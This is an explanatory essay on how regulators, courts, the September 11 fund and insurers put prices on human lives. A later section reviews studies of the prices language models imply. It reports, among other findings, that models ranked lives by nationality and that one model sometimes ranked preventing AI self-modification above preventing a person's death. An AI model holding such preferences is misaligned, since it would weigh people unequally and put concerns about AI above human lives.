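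### The contrast with regulation

*Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein, 2005) compares how regulators and courts value deaths. Regulators value the lost life itself and ignore lost income and the loss to dependents, while most courts do the reverse. Courts also usually award less for a child's death than for an adult's, whereas regulators generally treat the two as equal.

The two law professors think courts get the central question wrong, and their main argument is about deterrence. Suppose a factory's pollution can be expected to kill one neighbour, whose VSL is $6 million, and the factory could remove the risk for $3 million. The $3 million would be well spent, but if a court would award the family only $1.5 million, the owner saves money by leaving the danger in place. Damages of $6 million would make removing the risk the less expensive choice.

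The usual defence of leaving out the victim's own loss is that damages exist to compensate, and nobody can compensate the dead. Pressman, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, accepts that the omission may be no mistake if courts consider only who can still be compensated, but argues that it leaves future wrongdoers paying too little for deadly conduct. Critics of large awards add that VSL-sized damages would give heirs far more than they lost, and more than most people would choose to buy as life insurance. In reply to the first objection, Posner and Sunstein argue that deterrence depends only on what the wrongdoer pays, so the money could even go to the government.

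The deterrence argument is persuasive for companies that weigh the cost of safety against the cost of lawsuits, but less so for a distracted driver, who makes no such calculation and is probably insured. The professors also want regulatory agencies to count the losses of dependents and to stop using one number for every death. They estimate that their reforms would at least double average damages for wrongful death.

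### What juries award

Posner and Sunstein analyse a sample of trials from 2001 in the 75 largest US counties. The median award for a death was $961,000, and the mean was nearly $3.8 million. A few enormous verdicts raised the mean, and awards ranged from $705 to $120 million. Consumer prices have risen by about 80% since 2001, so the median would be roughly $1.7 million today.

The amounts in a second, less systematic collection of cases are hard to reconcile. A New York case over a 77-year-old killed in a collision with a train brought $10,000, while a Washington case over an 81-year-old killed in a car accident brought $1.75 million. An Ohio case over a nine-month-old who died after medical malpractice brought $7.5 million, and a Texas case over the death of a nine-year-old brought $276,000. The facts and defendants differed, but those differences seem unlikely to explain all of the variation.

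Plaintiffs also often receive less than the jury awards, because judges reduce some verdicts, appeals overturn others, and many families settle for less to avoid the wait. In one study the professors cite, plaintiffs who won million-dollar verdicts ended up with about 57% of what the jury had awarded. An AI advisor that estimated a claim's value from reported verdicts would probably give a grieving family too high a number.

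Statutory caps lower some awards further. Many states limit damages for pain, distress and lost companionship, especially in malpractice cases, but not damages for lost earnings. California's limit for a death was $250,000 from 1975 until 2022. A reform then introduced annual increases, which bring the limit for a claim against a doctor to $650,000 in 2026. If a jury awards $3 million for the loss of a child's companionship in such a case, the judge must cut the award to $650,000. A family that loses a highly paid surgeon could still collect $3 million in lost earnings. The cap therefore most affects compensation for the deaths of children, retired people and others without wages, which is already the lowest.

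Supporters of caps argue that they keep malpractice insurance affordable and restrain juries that have little guidance. Awards vary widely, which gives the second argument some support. But a cap only limits the highest awards and does not raise low ones, such as that of the family that received $10,000.

### Earnings tables that differ by race and sex

Expert witnesses use statistical tables to project the earnings of a child or a young worker. Some of these tables give separate averages for men and women or for different racial groups. Women have on average earned less than men and spent fewer years in paid work. If a table for women lowers projected earnings by 20%, the $880,000 of lost support in the earlier example falls to about $700,000.

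Experts who defend separate tables say that damages should replace what the family actually lost, and that the most specific data give the best prediction. But a group average includes the effects of past discrimination, and a court that uses it projects those effects decades into the future of someone who might have escaped them. Lower awards also weaken deterrence. If the death of a Black child costs a landlord less than the death of a white child, the landlord has less reason to remove lead paint from the homes of Black families.

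In 2015 Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in Brooklyn, refused to let a landlord use statistics about Hispanic people to reduce the damages owed to a boy poisoned by lead. California has prohibited reductions in lost-earnings damages based on race, ethnicity or gender since 2020, but many other states have no such rule. Software trained on past awards could reproduce racial, ethnic and gender differences even without using demographic statistics, because the award amounts already reflect them.

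### The September 11 fund

Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a fund to compensate the injured and the families of the dead, who gave up most rights to sue in return. Its administrator, the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, had to price nearly 3,000 deaths under one set of rules. Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, in *Final Report*, explain the formula, which began much as a court would:

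1. Take the victim's past income and benefits, normally counting income only up to $231,000 a year, and subtract taxes.
2. Project them over a normal working life with regular raises, and take off 3% for the risk of unemployment.
3. Subtract the victim's own consumption and convert the result to present value.
4. Add $250,000 for the death and $100,000 each for a spouse and every other dependent.
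5. Subtract life insurance, pensions and certain other payments the family received because of the death.

The fund used figures for men's working lives and wage growth for everybody, which raised women's projected earnings. It also set a single amount for suffering because officials could not justify concluding that one victim or family had suffered more than another.

Awards for a death ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million, with a mean of $2.08 million and a median of $1.68 million, after the deductions in the last step, which averaged about $856,000 per family. Under the rules, awards varied much less than incomes did. Families of people who had earned $4 million or more received about $6.4 million on average, less than six times the $1.1 million that went to families of people who had earned $1 to $24,999. Awards still differed substantially by occupation. By the fund's totals, firefighters'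 families received about $1.6 million on average, and families of people who had worked in finance or insurance received about $2.5 million.

Even with the men's tables applied to women, women's families received an average of $1.4 million, compared with $2.3 million for men's families. Differences in age, dependents and insurance may account for some of the gap, but each calculation also started from the victim's actual pay, which the tables did not change.

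The formula treated similar cases more consistently than juries had, but many families found the differences in payments insulting and took them as a verdict on the person they had lost. Feinberg said a firefighter's widow would ask, "Why am I receiving less money than the stockbroker's widow?" Others were angry that a couple who had saved for life insurance got less than neighbours who had spent their money on holidays. Feinberg concluded that any future fund should probably pay every family the same amount, though he conceded that this would be "rough justice" because equal payments would mean much more to some households than to others.

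### The prices that insurance implies

Courts and the fund set an amount for each death, but insurance often determines what a family actually receives, without anyone having decided what a death is worth. California, for example, requires drivers to carry at least $30,000 of cover for the injury or death of one person. If the truck driver in the earlier example had only that cover, no savings and no employer to share the liability, the family could win $1.5 million in court and collect $30,000. Legislators considered what drivers could afford when they set that minimum.

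Workers' compensation pays for injuries and deaths on the job according to schedules set by statute. Many states pay survivors a share of the worker's wages. California instead sets a total of $320,000 when a worker leaves three or more people who were wholly dependent on them, though payments to young children can continue beyond that total until they turn 18. The family does not have to prove fault, but it usually cannot sue the employer for more. The schedule by itself implies a price of $320,000, so an employer who considered only this payment would have no reason to spend $1 million on a guard rail expected to prevent one death. Fines, lost production and moral concern may change that decision.

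Health insurance rules can imply a price on life before anyone dies. Many American plans had a lifetime limit of $1 million or $2 million until the Affordable Care Act banned such limits on essential care. A patient whose treatment cost $250,000 a year would have reached a $1 million limit in four years. Claim rules can also imply a price, but less visibly. Suppose an insurer saves $4 million a year by making doctors get approval before ordering a scan, but the rule delays enough diagnoses to cause one extra death a year. By keeping the rule, the insurer acts as though preventing that death were worth less than $4 million. Its managers may never have estimated the deaths, and the employee or algorithm that applies the rule checks only whether a form is complete.

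Life insurance is different because the buyer chooses the amount, within limits the insurer sets based on income. A parent with a mortgage might buy $500,000 of cover, while a single person with no dependents might sensibly buy none. The payout reflects what the buyer thought survivors would need and what premium seemed affordable, so it isn't evidence of the value of the person's life or of the buyer's willingness to pay for safety.

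This distinction matters when a widow asks a chatbot whether an insurer's offer is fair. If the offer is a payout on her husband's life policy, she should compare it with the sum in the contract. If it comes from the insurer of the driver who killed him, she should compare it with what a court would probably award and what she could collect. A VSL of $14 million would mislead her in both cases.

### One death in each system

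The table applies each system to the 40-year-old in the court example. The NICE and ICER figures are their thresholds multiplied by the 19.5 discounted QALYs that the health department expects at that age, an estimate that is only approximate for England. The victim had $500,000 of life insurance, and the compensation figures exclude medical and funeral costs.

| Body | Price for this death | Question the figure answers |
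|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | What would a large group pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one fewer death? |
| Health department (HHS), regulatory analysis | $14.1 million | The same question, for health regulations |
| ICER | $2.0 million to $2.9 million | What is the most a treatment should cost if it saves all of this person's remaining healthy years? |
| NICE | $0.6 million to $0.9 million | What would the NHS normally spend on that treatment? |
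| Court, in most US states | About $1.5 million | What did the family lose in support, services and companionship? |
| September 11 fund | About $1.4 million, or $0.9 million after deducting the life insurance | What should public money add to what the family already has? |
| Workers' compensation, California | $320,000, or more while the children are young | What does the statute give three dependents, whoever was at fault? |
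| Driver's insurer, California minimum cover | At most $30,000 | How much cover did the law make the driver buy? |
| Life insurer | $500,000 | How much cover did the victim choose to buy? |

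## When two different prices really conflict

The Department of Transportation's price for the 40-year-old is almost 500 times that of the driver's insurer, but neither body has to think the other is wrong, because the department is deciding how much safety to buy and the insurer is paying out the cover that California required the driver to carry. Two official prices really conflict only when two bodies answer the same question, about the same people and with the same kind of money, and reach different figures. Money is of the same kind if it comes from the same source and could otherwise have bought the same things. The money a driver spends on a safer car, a hospital's fixed budget and the money a company owes a widow are all different kinds.

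Other conflicts are only apparent, and arithmetic resolves some of them. An analyst can close most of the gap between the EPA's published VSL and Transportation's by updating the EPA's figure for inflation, without choosing between the two. The US health department's $14.1 million per death and $611,000 per life year are also the same price in different units. Hammitt and Tunçel (2022), in *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy*, checked this kind of conversion by asking about 1,000 US residents what they would pay to gain between one and four weeks of life expectancy. The answers averaged about $500,000 per year of life, roughly the figure obtained by dividing a standard VSL into life years. The match is imperfect because timing also matters. For the same gain in life expectancy, some people preferred a lower risk over the next decade and others preferred to spread the reduction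 over the rest of their lives.

Official prices can also differ because they cover different populations. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* warns that poorer countries cannot simply adopt American figures, since incomes, life expectancy and attitudes to risk all vary. Adler, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *How to Balance Lives and Livelihoods in a Pandemic*, illustrate the usual adjustment for income, which turns a US figure of about $10 million into $1.65 million for a country with an average income of $10,000. The adjustment is rough, partly because it depends on how income is measured. Hammitt (2017), in *Extrapolating the value per statistical life between populations*, notes that Americans are about 20 times richer than Vietnamese people by GDP per person but 30 times richer by household consumption. If the VSL rose in proportion to income, $10 million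 in the United States would become $500,000 in Vietnam using GDP and about $330,000 using consumption.

Any two populations differ in some way, so a difference explains a disagreement between their prices only if it would move the prices in the right direction and by enough. Income doesn't explain the gap between Australia and New Zealand, because Australia is richer but has the lower price.

### Where the VSL comes from

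Income matters so much because of how economists define the VSL. In the standard model, which Hammitt sets out, a person has wealth w and a probability p of surviving the year. Utility measures how good an outcome is for that person. Wealth gives utility A(w) if the person lives and D(w) if the person dies, mostly through what it does for heirs. Expected utility is then

p × A(w) + (1 − p) × D(w)

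Suppose a safety measure raises p by a tiny amount. Expected utility rises by that amount times A(w) − D(w), which is the gain from being alive. Each dollar the person pays for the measure lowers expected utility by what a dollar is worth to them, averaged over living and dying. At the most they would pay, the gain and the loss are equal, so the payment per unit of survival probability is

VSL = [A(w) − D(w)] ÷ [p × A′(w) + (1 − p) × D′(w)]

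where A′(w) and D′(w) are the utility of one more dollar in life and after death. In words, the VSL is the gain in utility from being alive divided by the expected marginal utility of wealth.

To get numbers, suppose that money has no value to the person after death and that utility in life is logarithmic, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Then D(w) is zero and A(w) is ln(w/s), where s is the wealth at which living is no better than dying, here $1,000. An extra dollar adds 1/w to utility in life. If the risk of death is tiny, p is almost 1 and the formula reduces to VSL = w × ln(w/s).

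| Wealth | Gain in utility from being alive | Utility of an extra dollar | VSL | Payment to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 6.9 | 1 millionth | $6.9 million | $69 |
| $2 million | 7.6 | half a millionth | $15.2 million | $152 |

Doubling wealth more than doubles the VSL, but the gain from being alive rises by only 10%. Most of the increase in VSL occurs because a dollar matters half as much to the richer person. Courard-Hauri and Lauer (2012) argue more generally in *Taking “All Men Are Created Equal” Seriously* that a VSL gap between rich and poor reflects how much people value extra money rather than how much they value their own lives.

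The size of the gap depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists call relative risk aversion. Hammitt proves that when wealth rises by 1%, the percentage rise in the VSL is always larger than this number, and cites plausible values from about 0.5 to 2.5. At a value of 2, doubling someone's wealth would more than quadruple their VSL.

It also matters who pays. If a rule costs each person $100 and removes a 1 in 100,000 risk, the richer person in the table gains, but the poorer one, who would pay only $69, would rather keep the money. Sunstein, in *The value of a statistical life*, calls cases where the people protected also pay the "Easy Cases", and thinks willingness to pay is usually the right basis for them. If a factory owner pays instead, the poorer person has good reason to want the rule, and the $69 is no longer a good guide to whether it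 helps them. Two agencies could therefore use different prices for the same group without contradicting each other if one charges the group for its protection and the other charges somebody else.

The model's VSL depends heavily on its assumptions. It would fall by half, to about $3.5 million, if this person valued money left to heirs half as much as money in life. It also works only for small risks, a limit that Adler (2020), in *What should we spend to save lives in a pandemic?*, considers serious for a disease like COVID-19. Multiplying the VSL by a 10% risk of death implies that the person with $1 million would pay $691,000 to remove the risk, but solving the original equation gives just under $500,000. Even to escape certain death, they would pay at most $999,000, because anything more would leave them too poor for life to be worth living in this model.

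### Why a fixed budget means a lower price

Willingness to pay is the wrong price for a health service that can't raise its own budget. Suppose the service could gain a QALY for £15,000 by expanding its existing treatments, and a company offers a new drug at £30,000 per QALY. Spending £3 million on the drug gains 100 QALYs, but cutting £3 million from existing treatments to fund it loses 200. Patients as a whole are worse off, even if the public would pay £70,000 for each QALY.

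These are close to real British figures. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025) reports that the health department used £70,000 per QALY to value the benefits of raising the legal age for buying tobacco. That price comes from the Green Book, the government's guide to appraising policies. But *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* reports that the same department has used £15,000 in other impact assessments. The department based the lower figure on research finding that each extra £10 million of National Health Service (NHS) spending gained 773 QALYs, or one for every £12,936.

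*Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, from the ABPI, the trade association of Britain's drug companies, calls the gap between £15,000 and £70,000 a "large discrepancy". The two figures don't conflict, because £70,000 is what a QALY is worth to society and £15,000 is what it costs the NHS to produce one. An economist can use both in one calculation. Taking £1 million from the NHS loses about 67 QALYs, which are worth about £4.7 million. If both figures are right, Parliament has a strong case for giving the NHS more money, but the NHS still shouldn't pay £70,000 per QALY for a drug from its existing budget.

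The gap appears elsewhere too. For the country with an average income of $10,000, Adler and colleagues use willingness to pay to get a value of about $50,000 per life year. The World Health Organization has suggested that a treatment is good value if it costs less than the average income per QALY, and may be worth its cost at up to three times that income. In this country, those thresholds are $10,000 and $30,000.

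A smaller gap between two British prices is more of a problem. NICE has defended its threshold by referring to the health that new treatments displace, according to *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*. On that reasoning, NICE's old range of £20,000 to £30,000 and the department's £15,000 measured the same thing for the same patients and the same budget. Inflation explains part of the difference. ABPI calculates that £15,000 in 2016 prices had become £19,085 by the start of 2025, which is just below the bottom of NICE's old range but almost £11,000 below the top. The conflict is real, and better evidence could in principle settle it, but for now the estimates listed by Zamora and Towse (2022) range from £5,000 to £18,317.

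### Figures chosen for their results

NICE's new range of £25,000 to £35,000 has a different kind of justification. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) proposed giving ministers the power to set the threshold so that they could consider "factors wider than health economics". The Department listed improving the commercial environment for drug companies among the reasons for the increase that accompanied the US trade deal. It also described the original range as a pragmatic compromise reflecting patterns in NICE's past decisions, so the old figures were never purely an estimate of displaced health either.

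The department argues in its defence that elected ministers should answer for the threshold because it affects trade and investment as well as patients, and that NICE would still judge each medicine independently. This is a reasonable argument about who should decide, but it isn't evidence that a year of health became more valuable or that the NHS became worse at producing one. At £35,000 per QALY, £1 million buys about 29 QALYs, while at ABPI's updated figure of £19,085 the same money would buy about 52 elsewhere in the NHS. Ministers may think investment and faster access to medicines are worth that loss.

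One way to identify such a figure is to ask whether the reasons for it would still hold if it led to an unwelcome decision. An inflation adjustment passes this test, because prices have risen whatever the analyst hopes to find, but a threshold raised to secure a trade deal fails it. An AI advisor working for NICE would still have to apply the new range, but it would be a mistake to average that range with research estimates as though it were another measurement.

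### Preventing a death and compensating for it

In the example, the same preferences give the person with $1 million a VSL of $6.9 million and no reason to buy life insurance, because money has no value to them after death. In Hammitt's model, if insurers offered fair terms, this person would move as much wealth as possible from their estate into their lifetime, for instance by buying an annuity. A parent would want some insurance, but the amount would depend on what the children need, not on how much the parent wants to live.

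Damages that restore a family's losses can therefore be far below the VSL without contradicting it. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* describes tort law as a system of repair that cannot make up for an irreparable loss such as death. Preventing such losses is then a job for regulation, and some federal rules require more precaution than a cost-benefit test would.

This defence fails if courts also use damages to make companies careful, as Posner and Sunstein want. A court with that aim must decide how much a factory should spend to avoid killing a neighbour, which is the same question a regulator faces. If the court then awards $1.5 million where a regulator would count $14 million, the two prices really conflict. Whether the two institutions disagree therefore depends on the purpose of damages, which lawyers haven't settled.

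### Children, cancer and a trapped miner

In 2023 the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the VSL for children. Kniesner and Viscusi (2024), in *A Tale of the Tails*, explain that a higher figure is attractive because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a 40-year-old. Pricing by life expectancy would therefore raise a $12 million VSL to $23.6 million. But the amounts adults accept for their own risks don't follow the years they have left. In wage studies the VSL is $6.1 million at age 18, peaks at $14.3 million at 46 and falls to $9.4 million at 62.

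Children don't make such choices, so economists look at what parents do to protect them. One study of car seats implied a price of only $1.4 million for the life of a child under five. Another implied $6.4 million to $11.5 million, within the range for adults' own use of seat belts. A study of car purchases found that buyers valued children's and adults' safety about equally, while one of bicycle helmets found a lower value for children. Kniesner and Viscusi prefer one figure for all ages in most cases, and the mixed evidence gives little support for doubling the price for children. If the commission doubles that price while the Department of Transportation keeps one price for everyone, the two prices really conflict, because both agencies are valuing the prevention of a young child's death, whether in a faulty cot or behind a reversing car.

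An agency that priced cancer deaths above road deaths would not be contradicting the Department of Transportation, because the risks differ. The EPA has said there is enough evidence that people will pay more to avoid cancer than to avoid a sudden death, partly because of the long illness and partly out of dread. Equal prices can also hide a disagreement. The EPA's guidance still recommends the same VSL for every cause of death, as other agencies do, despite the EPA's own reading of the evidence.

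The case of a known victim is harder still. Suppose a mine-safety agency refuses to spend $30 million on roof supports that would prevent three deaths, then spends $30 million digging out one trapped miner. Thomas Schelling drew a similar contrast in his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He wrote that strangers will mail coins to a six-year-old girl who needs an operation to live until Christmas, but few will mourn if hospitals decline for lack of a sales tax and slightly more people die.

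The miner's own willingness to pay can't justify the difference, because the rescue cost $30 million and the miner couldn't pay more than their wealth. Great danger does make people willing to pay more for each bit of safety, since money they keep will probably be useless to them. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect, and in the earlier example it doubles the VSL to $13.8 million for someone with a 50% chance of survival.

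A better defence is that the miner's claim to help now is stronger than that of any worker whose risk the roof supports would slightly reduce. Adler and colleagues distinguish judging a policy by people's prospects from judging it by how they end up. Someone who gives priority to the people with the worst prospects will favour rescuing the miner, while someone who looks only at how people end up will favour the supports, because three people would survive instead of one. Before the accident, when nobody knew who would be trapped, every worker would have been safer with the supports.

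By the definition above, the agency's two prices really conflict, because it had the same budget and workforce both times and only its knowledge of the victim's name had changed. People who think that knowing the name creates a new duty will reply that the question changed too. Economic data can't settle that disagreement, so an AI advisor that applied the VSL to the rescue without saying so would be taking a side in a moral dispute.

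### Whether anyone can compare life and money

Some critics think all these prices rest on a mistake. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality*, argues that human life and the environment are not mere commodities and that policy should not value them as if they were. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, note that nobody can buy the right to kill someone, whether for $6.3 million, the VSL at the time, or any other sum.

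Economists usually reply that the VSL prices small risks, not lives. Schelling introduced the term hoping to avoid the moral problem of valuing a life, but Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, thinks this only made the problem worse. Heinzerling and Ackerman answer that if a life has infinite value, a millionth of it is still infinite and can't be worth $6.30. They also accuse regulators of forgetting the distinction between risks and lives. If a rule cuts exposure to a carcinogen today and prevents a death in 20 years, the government discounts the benefit from the date of the death. If the benefit were the lower risk, people would receive it as soon as the rule took effect.

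Their other objections concern what the VSL leaves out. It measures what people pay for their own safety, although many care at least as much about their children's, and the EPA agrees that people often pay more when others benefit too. It also leaves out consent. Skiing for a day, working in construction for a day and drinking 20 litres of water with arsenic at the old legal limit carry about the same risk of death, but the skier chose the risk, unlike the person drinking tap water. People may also want different things as citizens than as customers. When the philosopher Mark Sagoff asked students about a proposed ski resort in a wilderness area, they opposed it but planned to ski there if somebody built it.

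The main reply is that every budget implies a price on life, so a city that rejects safer crossings because of their cost has set a price even if it refuses to name one. Also, if life had infinite value, even a one-in-a-million risk of death would be infinitely bad. Nobody could then justify driving to see a friend, and a government couldn't choose between two safety programmes because both would be infinitely valuable.

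The reply is sound, but it shows less than economists sometimes suggest. Parents who bought and used car seats acted as though preventing a child's death were worth $1.4 million, but hardly any would accept that figure as their child's worth to them. They had limited time and money, and the figure is a by-product of how they spent them. An implied price shows that someone made a trade-off, but not that they made it by comparing a life with a sum of money, or that they should have.

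Even if the critics are right about what a life is worth, the conflicts between official prices therefore remain. Someone who rejects every VSL can still object when an agency spends $30 million to prevent one death and the same money would have prevented three among the same people, because that objection requires comparing only the number of deaths, not putting a price on them.

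## The prices that language models supply themselves

When nobody gives an AI advisor a price on life, its recommendations still imply one. The simplest way to find that price would be to ask the model, but no published study seems to have asked language models for a value of a statistical life (VSL) or a cost-effectiveness threshold, or checked whether they default to American figures when the user names no country. The closest is *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), which asks models what it costs, and what it should cost, to avoid emissions of carbon dioxide, nitrogen and phosphorus.

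A model asked what price it puts on a life could quote the EPA's VSL correctly and then give advice that implies a different one, much as the EPA's air office once departed from the agency's own guidelines. Most researchers have inferred prices from models' choices instead of asking for them.

### Forced choices and exchange rates

In a forced choice, a researcher describes two outcomes and makes the model pick one. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to use this method to compare the value of lives in different countries. The team tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting Earth, and ran a separate experiment on lives. Each question read "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B". The team asked about each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came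 first, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

They then converted these frequencies into utilities, which are scores for how strongly a model's choices favour each outcome. The method assumes that an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

Φ[(μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)]

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If x is one combined standard deviation ahead, the model picks x about 84% of the time. A computer finds the averages and standard deviations that best reproduce all the choices. This works only if the choices are fairly consistent, and in the largest models they were. Fewer than 1% of the sampled triples went in a circle, with x beating y,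 y beating z and z beating x.

To get an exchange rate, the team fitted a curve for each country to the utility of saving N people there:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Two groups count equally when their curves give the same utility. If a is 0.5 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 1.15 higher for Japan, then saving ten Americans has the same utility as saving one Japanese person, because 0.5 × ln(10) is about 1.15. The team reported roughly this ten-to-one rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a blog post by Arctotherium, recounts the wider ranking, in which Nigerians came first, at about 20 times the value of Americans, followed by Pakistanis and Indians.

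These exchange rates differ greatly from official prices. Economists who adjust a VSL for income get lower figures for poorer countries, whereas GPT-4o's choices favoured people in several poorer countries. Regulators also count preventing 100 deaths as ten times as good as preventing ten, but on a logarithmic curve, going from ten lives to 100 adds the same utility as going from one to ten.

The ten-to-one rate may not hold for current models. The *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, a follow-up from the Center for AI Safety, the organization behind the original study, covers newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. But it ranks countries by how much models trust them and welcome their influence, not by how much models value their people's lives. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) asked seven newer models to choose between saving people of different nationalities.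 The fitted utilities predicted 93% of the choices held back for testing, so consistent rankings of lives have not disappeared.

### How the task changes the price

A consistent ranking would be more useful if it stayed the same wherever people used the model. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* by putting identical choices inside different tasks. They told the model it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and let it reason within that task before choosing. In a fifth, neutral context, they gave it only the question.

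The study used 50 outcomes, including one death averted in each of seven world regions and sums of money from $1 to $100 million. It asked each model about all 1,225 pairs of outcomes, ten times in each order in each of the five contexts, which produced 122,500 votes per model. The five models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates differently from the earlier study, setting the utility of "no change" at zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. If preventing a death scores 3 and receiving $1 million scores 1.5, the rate is 2. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the highest rate across the five contexts by the lowest. The median ratio was 2.47, and for human life against money it was 1.89. Context mattered least for Llama 3.1 8B, with a median of 1.69, and most for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 3.68, so choosing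 a more capable model may not make the rates more consistent.

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double from one context to another. That follows only if utility rises in proportion to money, which it may not. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 3 and $100 million has a utility of 4. If the utility of preventing a death rises from 3 to 4, it grows by only a third, but the equivalent sum of money grows a hundredfold. The factor of 1.89 therefore shows that the rate is unstable, but not how far a price in dollars would move.

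Some of that instability is noise. The highest of five uncertain estimates will exceed the lowest even if context has no effect. The typical difference between two contexts was smaller than that gap, a factor of about 1.4 for the value of life relative to money. But context clearly does have an effect, because 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts in tests that allowed for chance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing a death in six of the seven regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script, and in none for any other task.

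The broad order of outcomes stayed stable across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, where 1 means an identical order. Saving lives generally ranked above receiving money, which ranked above owing it, and extreme world events such as nuclear war changed least in rank. Rewording a question mattered less than changing the task. In a companion experiment on how models rank countries by traits such as culture and democracy, changing the task significantly altered 37% of the comparisons for one Llama model, while paraphrasing altered 10%.

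So an AI advisor will probably value a life above a small sum of money in any office, but a benefit-cost analysis requires a specific dollar value. Suppose the Department of Transportation and HHS use the same model, and neither enters its own VSL. Their official figures differ by less than 1%, so even a small effect of context on the model's figure could create a bigger conflict than the one between their guidelines. Staff in each department would see only their own results and have no reason to suspect a conflict.

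The size of the effect in government work is unknown, because all the contexts were everyday writing tasks and none was legal or medical. Testing the model with bare questions before buying it would not reliably show this either, because the neutral context gave some of the most unusual rankings and was a poor guide to the others.

### What models charge for an hour

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025), a University of Antwerp study, measured the price of a person's time rather than a life. The researchers told models to decide whether a user who had just arrived at an appointment should wait in exchange for a partial refund. They varied the refund to find the amount at which each model switched from refusing to accepting. For an hour's wait, that amount ranged from €0.20 with Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Llama 3.3 70B, it was €0.96 when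 the researchers asked in English but more than €1,000 when they asked in Chinese.

The differences have persisted in newer models. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to five of them in October, changing only the user's country. It covered 193 countries and three wordings of the question, with offers from $1 to $25.

| Model | Average price of an hour, Africa | Average price of an hour, Europe |
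|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $4.60 | $8.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 |

All five models priced Europeans' time highest, and four priced Africans' time lowest. This is the reverse of GPT-4o's ranking of lives, but the two results don't contradict each other. An hour's delay costs more in lost earnings where wages are higher, and one can accept that without thinking that a richer person's life matters more. The reversal does mean that a model's price for one thing is a poor guide to its price for another.

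Average income accounted for more than 80% of the variation between countries in the prices from DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. These two models adjusted their prices for income without being told to, much as an economist adjusts a VSL. At least for time, then, they do not apply an American price everywhere once they know the user's country. With Mistral Large 3, income accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, and one of the three wordings produced $25 for every country. The limits on the offers may also hide larger differences, since He and colleagues recorded any price above $25 as $25.

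The choice of model often affected the implied price more than the country did. Mistral Large 3's implied price for an hour of an African user's time was 15 times GLM-5.2's. A public body that switched model suppliers could therefore change its implied prices without anyone deciding to.

*Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) found that GPT-4o's valuations of travel time were close to people's and varied with income and trip purpose in similar ways.

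### Choosing between whole lives

The best evidence that a model can reproduce human values comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026). The researchers gave pairs of short life stories to GPT-5.4 and to about 2,900 Americans and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories described work, family, friendships and death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as household income, hardship at work and age at death, which ranged from 60 to 90.

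Two people who read the same pair chose the same story 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between GPT-5.4 and a person was 0.33 when the model answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first. So the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The team ran the model before releasing any results, so it could not have copied the answers from them.

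The model has an advantage partly because people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. After adjusting for this inconsistency and for real differences in taste, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the majority's true favourite in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first.

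Putting a price on a longer life proved harder. The study infers this price from how strongly choices respond to longevity compared with income. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its implied value of longevity was about 45% higher than the human figure, a gap that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, the value was more than twice the human figure, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but worse at setting the price. Neither figure is a VSL, because the stories involve trade-offs between income and age at death, not between income and a small risk of dying.

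The model also seems to predict what a typical American wants better than what a particular American wants. Giving it each respondent's age, gender, family situation and attitudes did not meaningfully improve the results. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found a similar limit with 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on a real participant in a European survey. The simulated answers varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the real answers, because the models relied on a few cues about each person. An official who wants an average may be able to use such a model, but a patient who asks whether a treatment is worth its cost would probably get an answer that reflects the average person's preferences.

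### From forced choices to real advice

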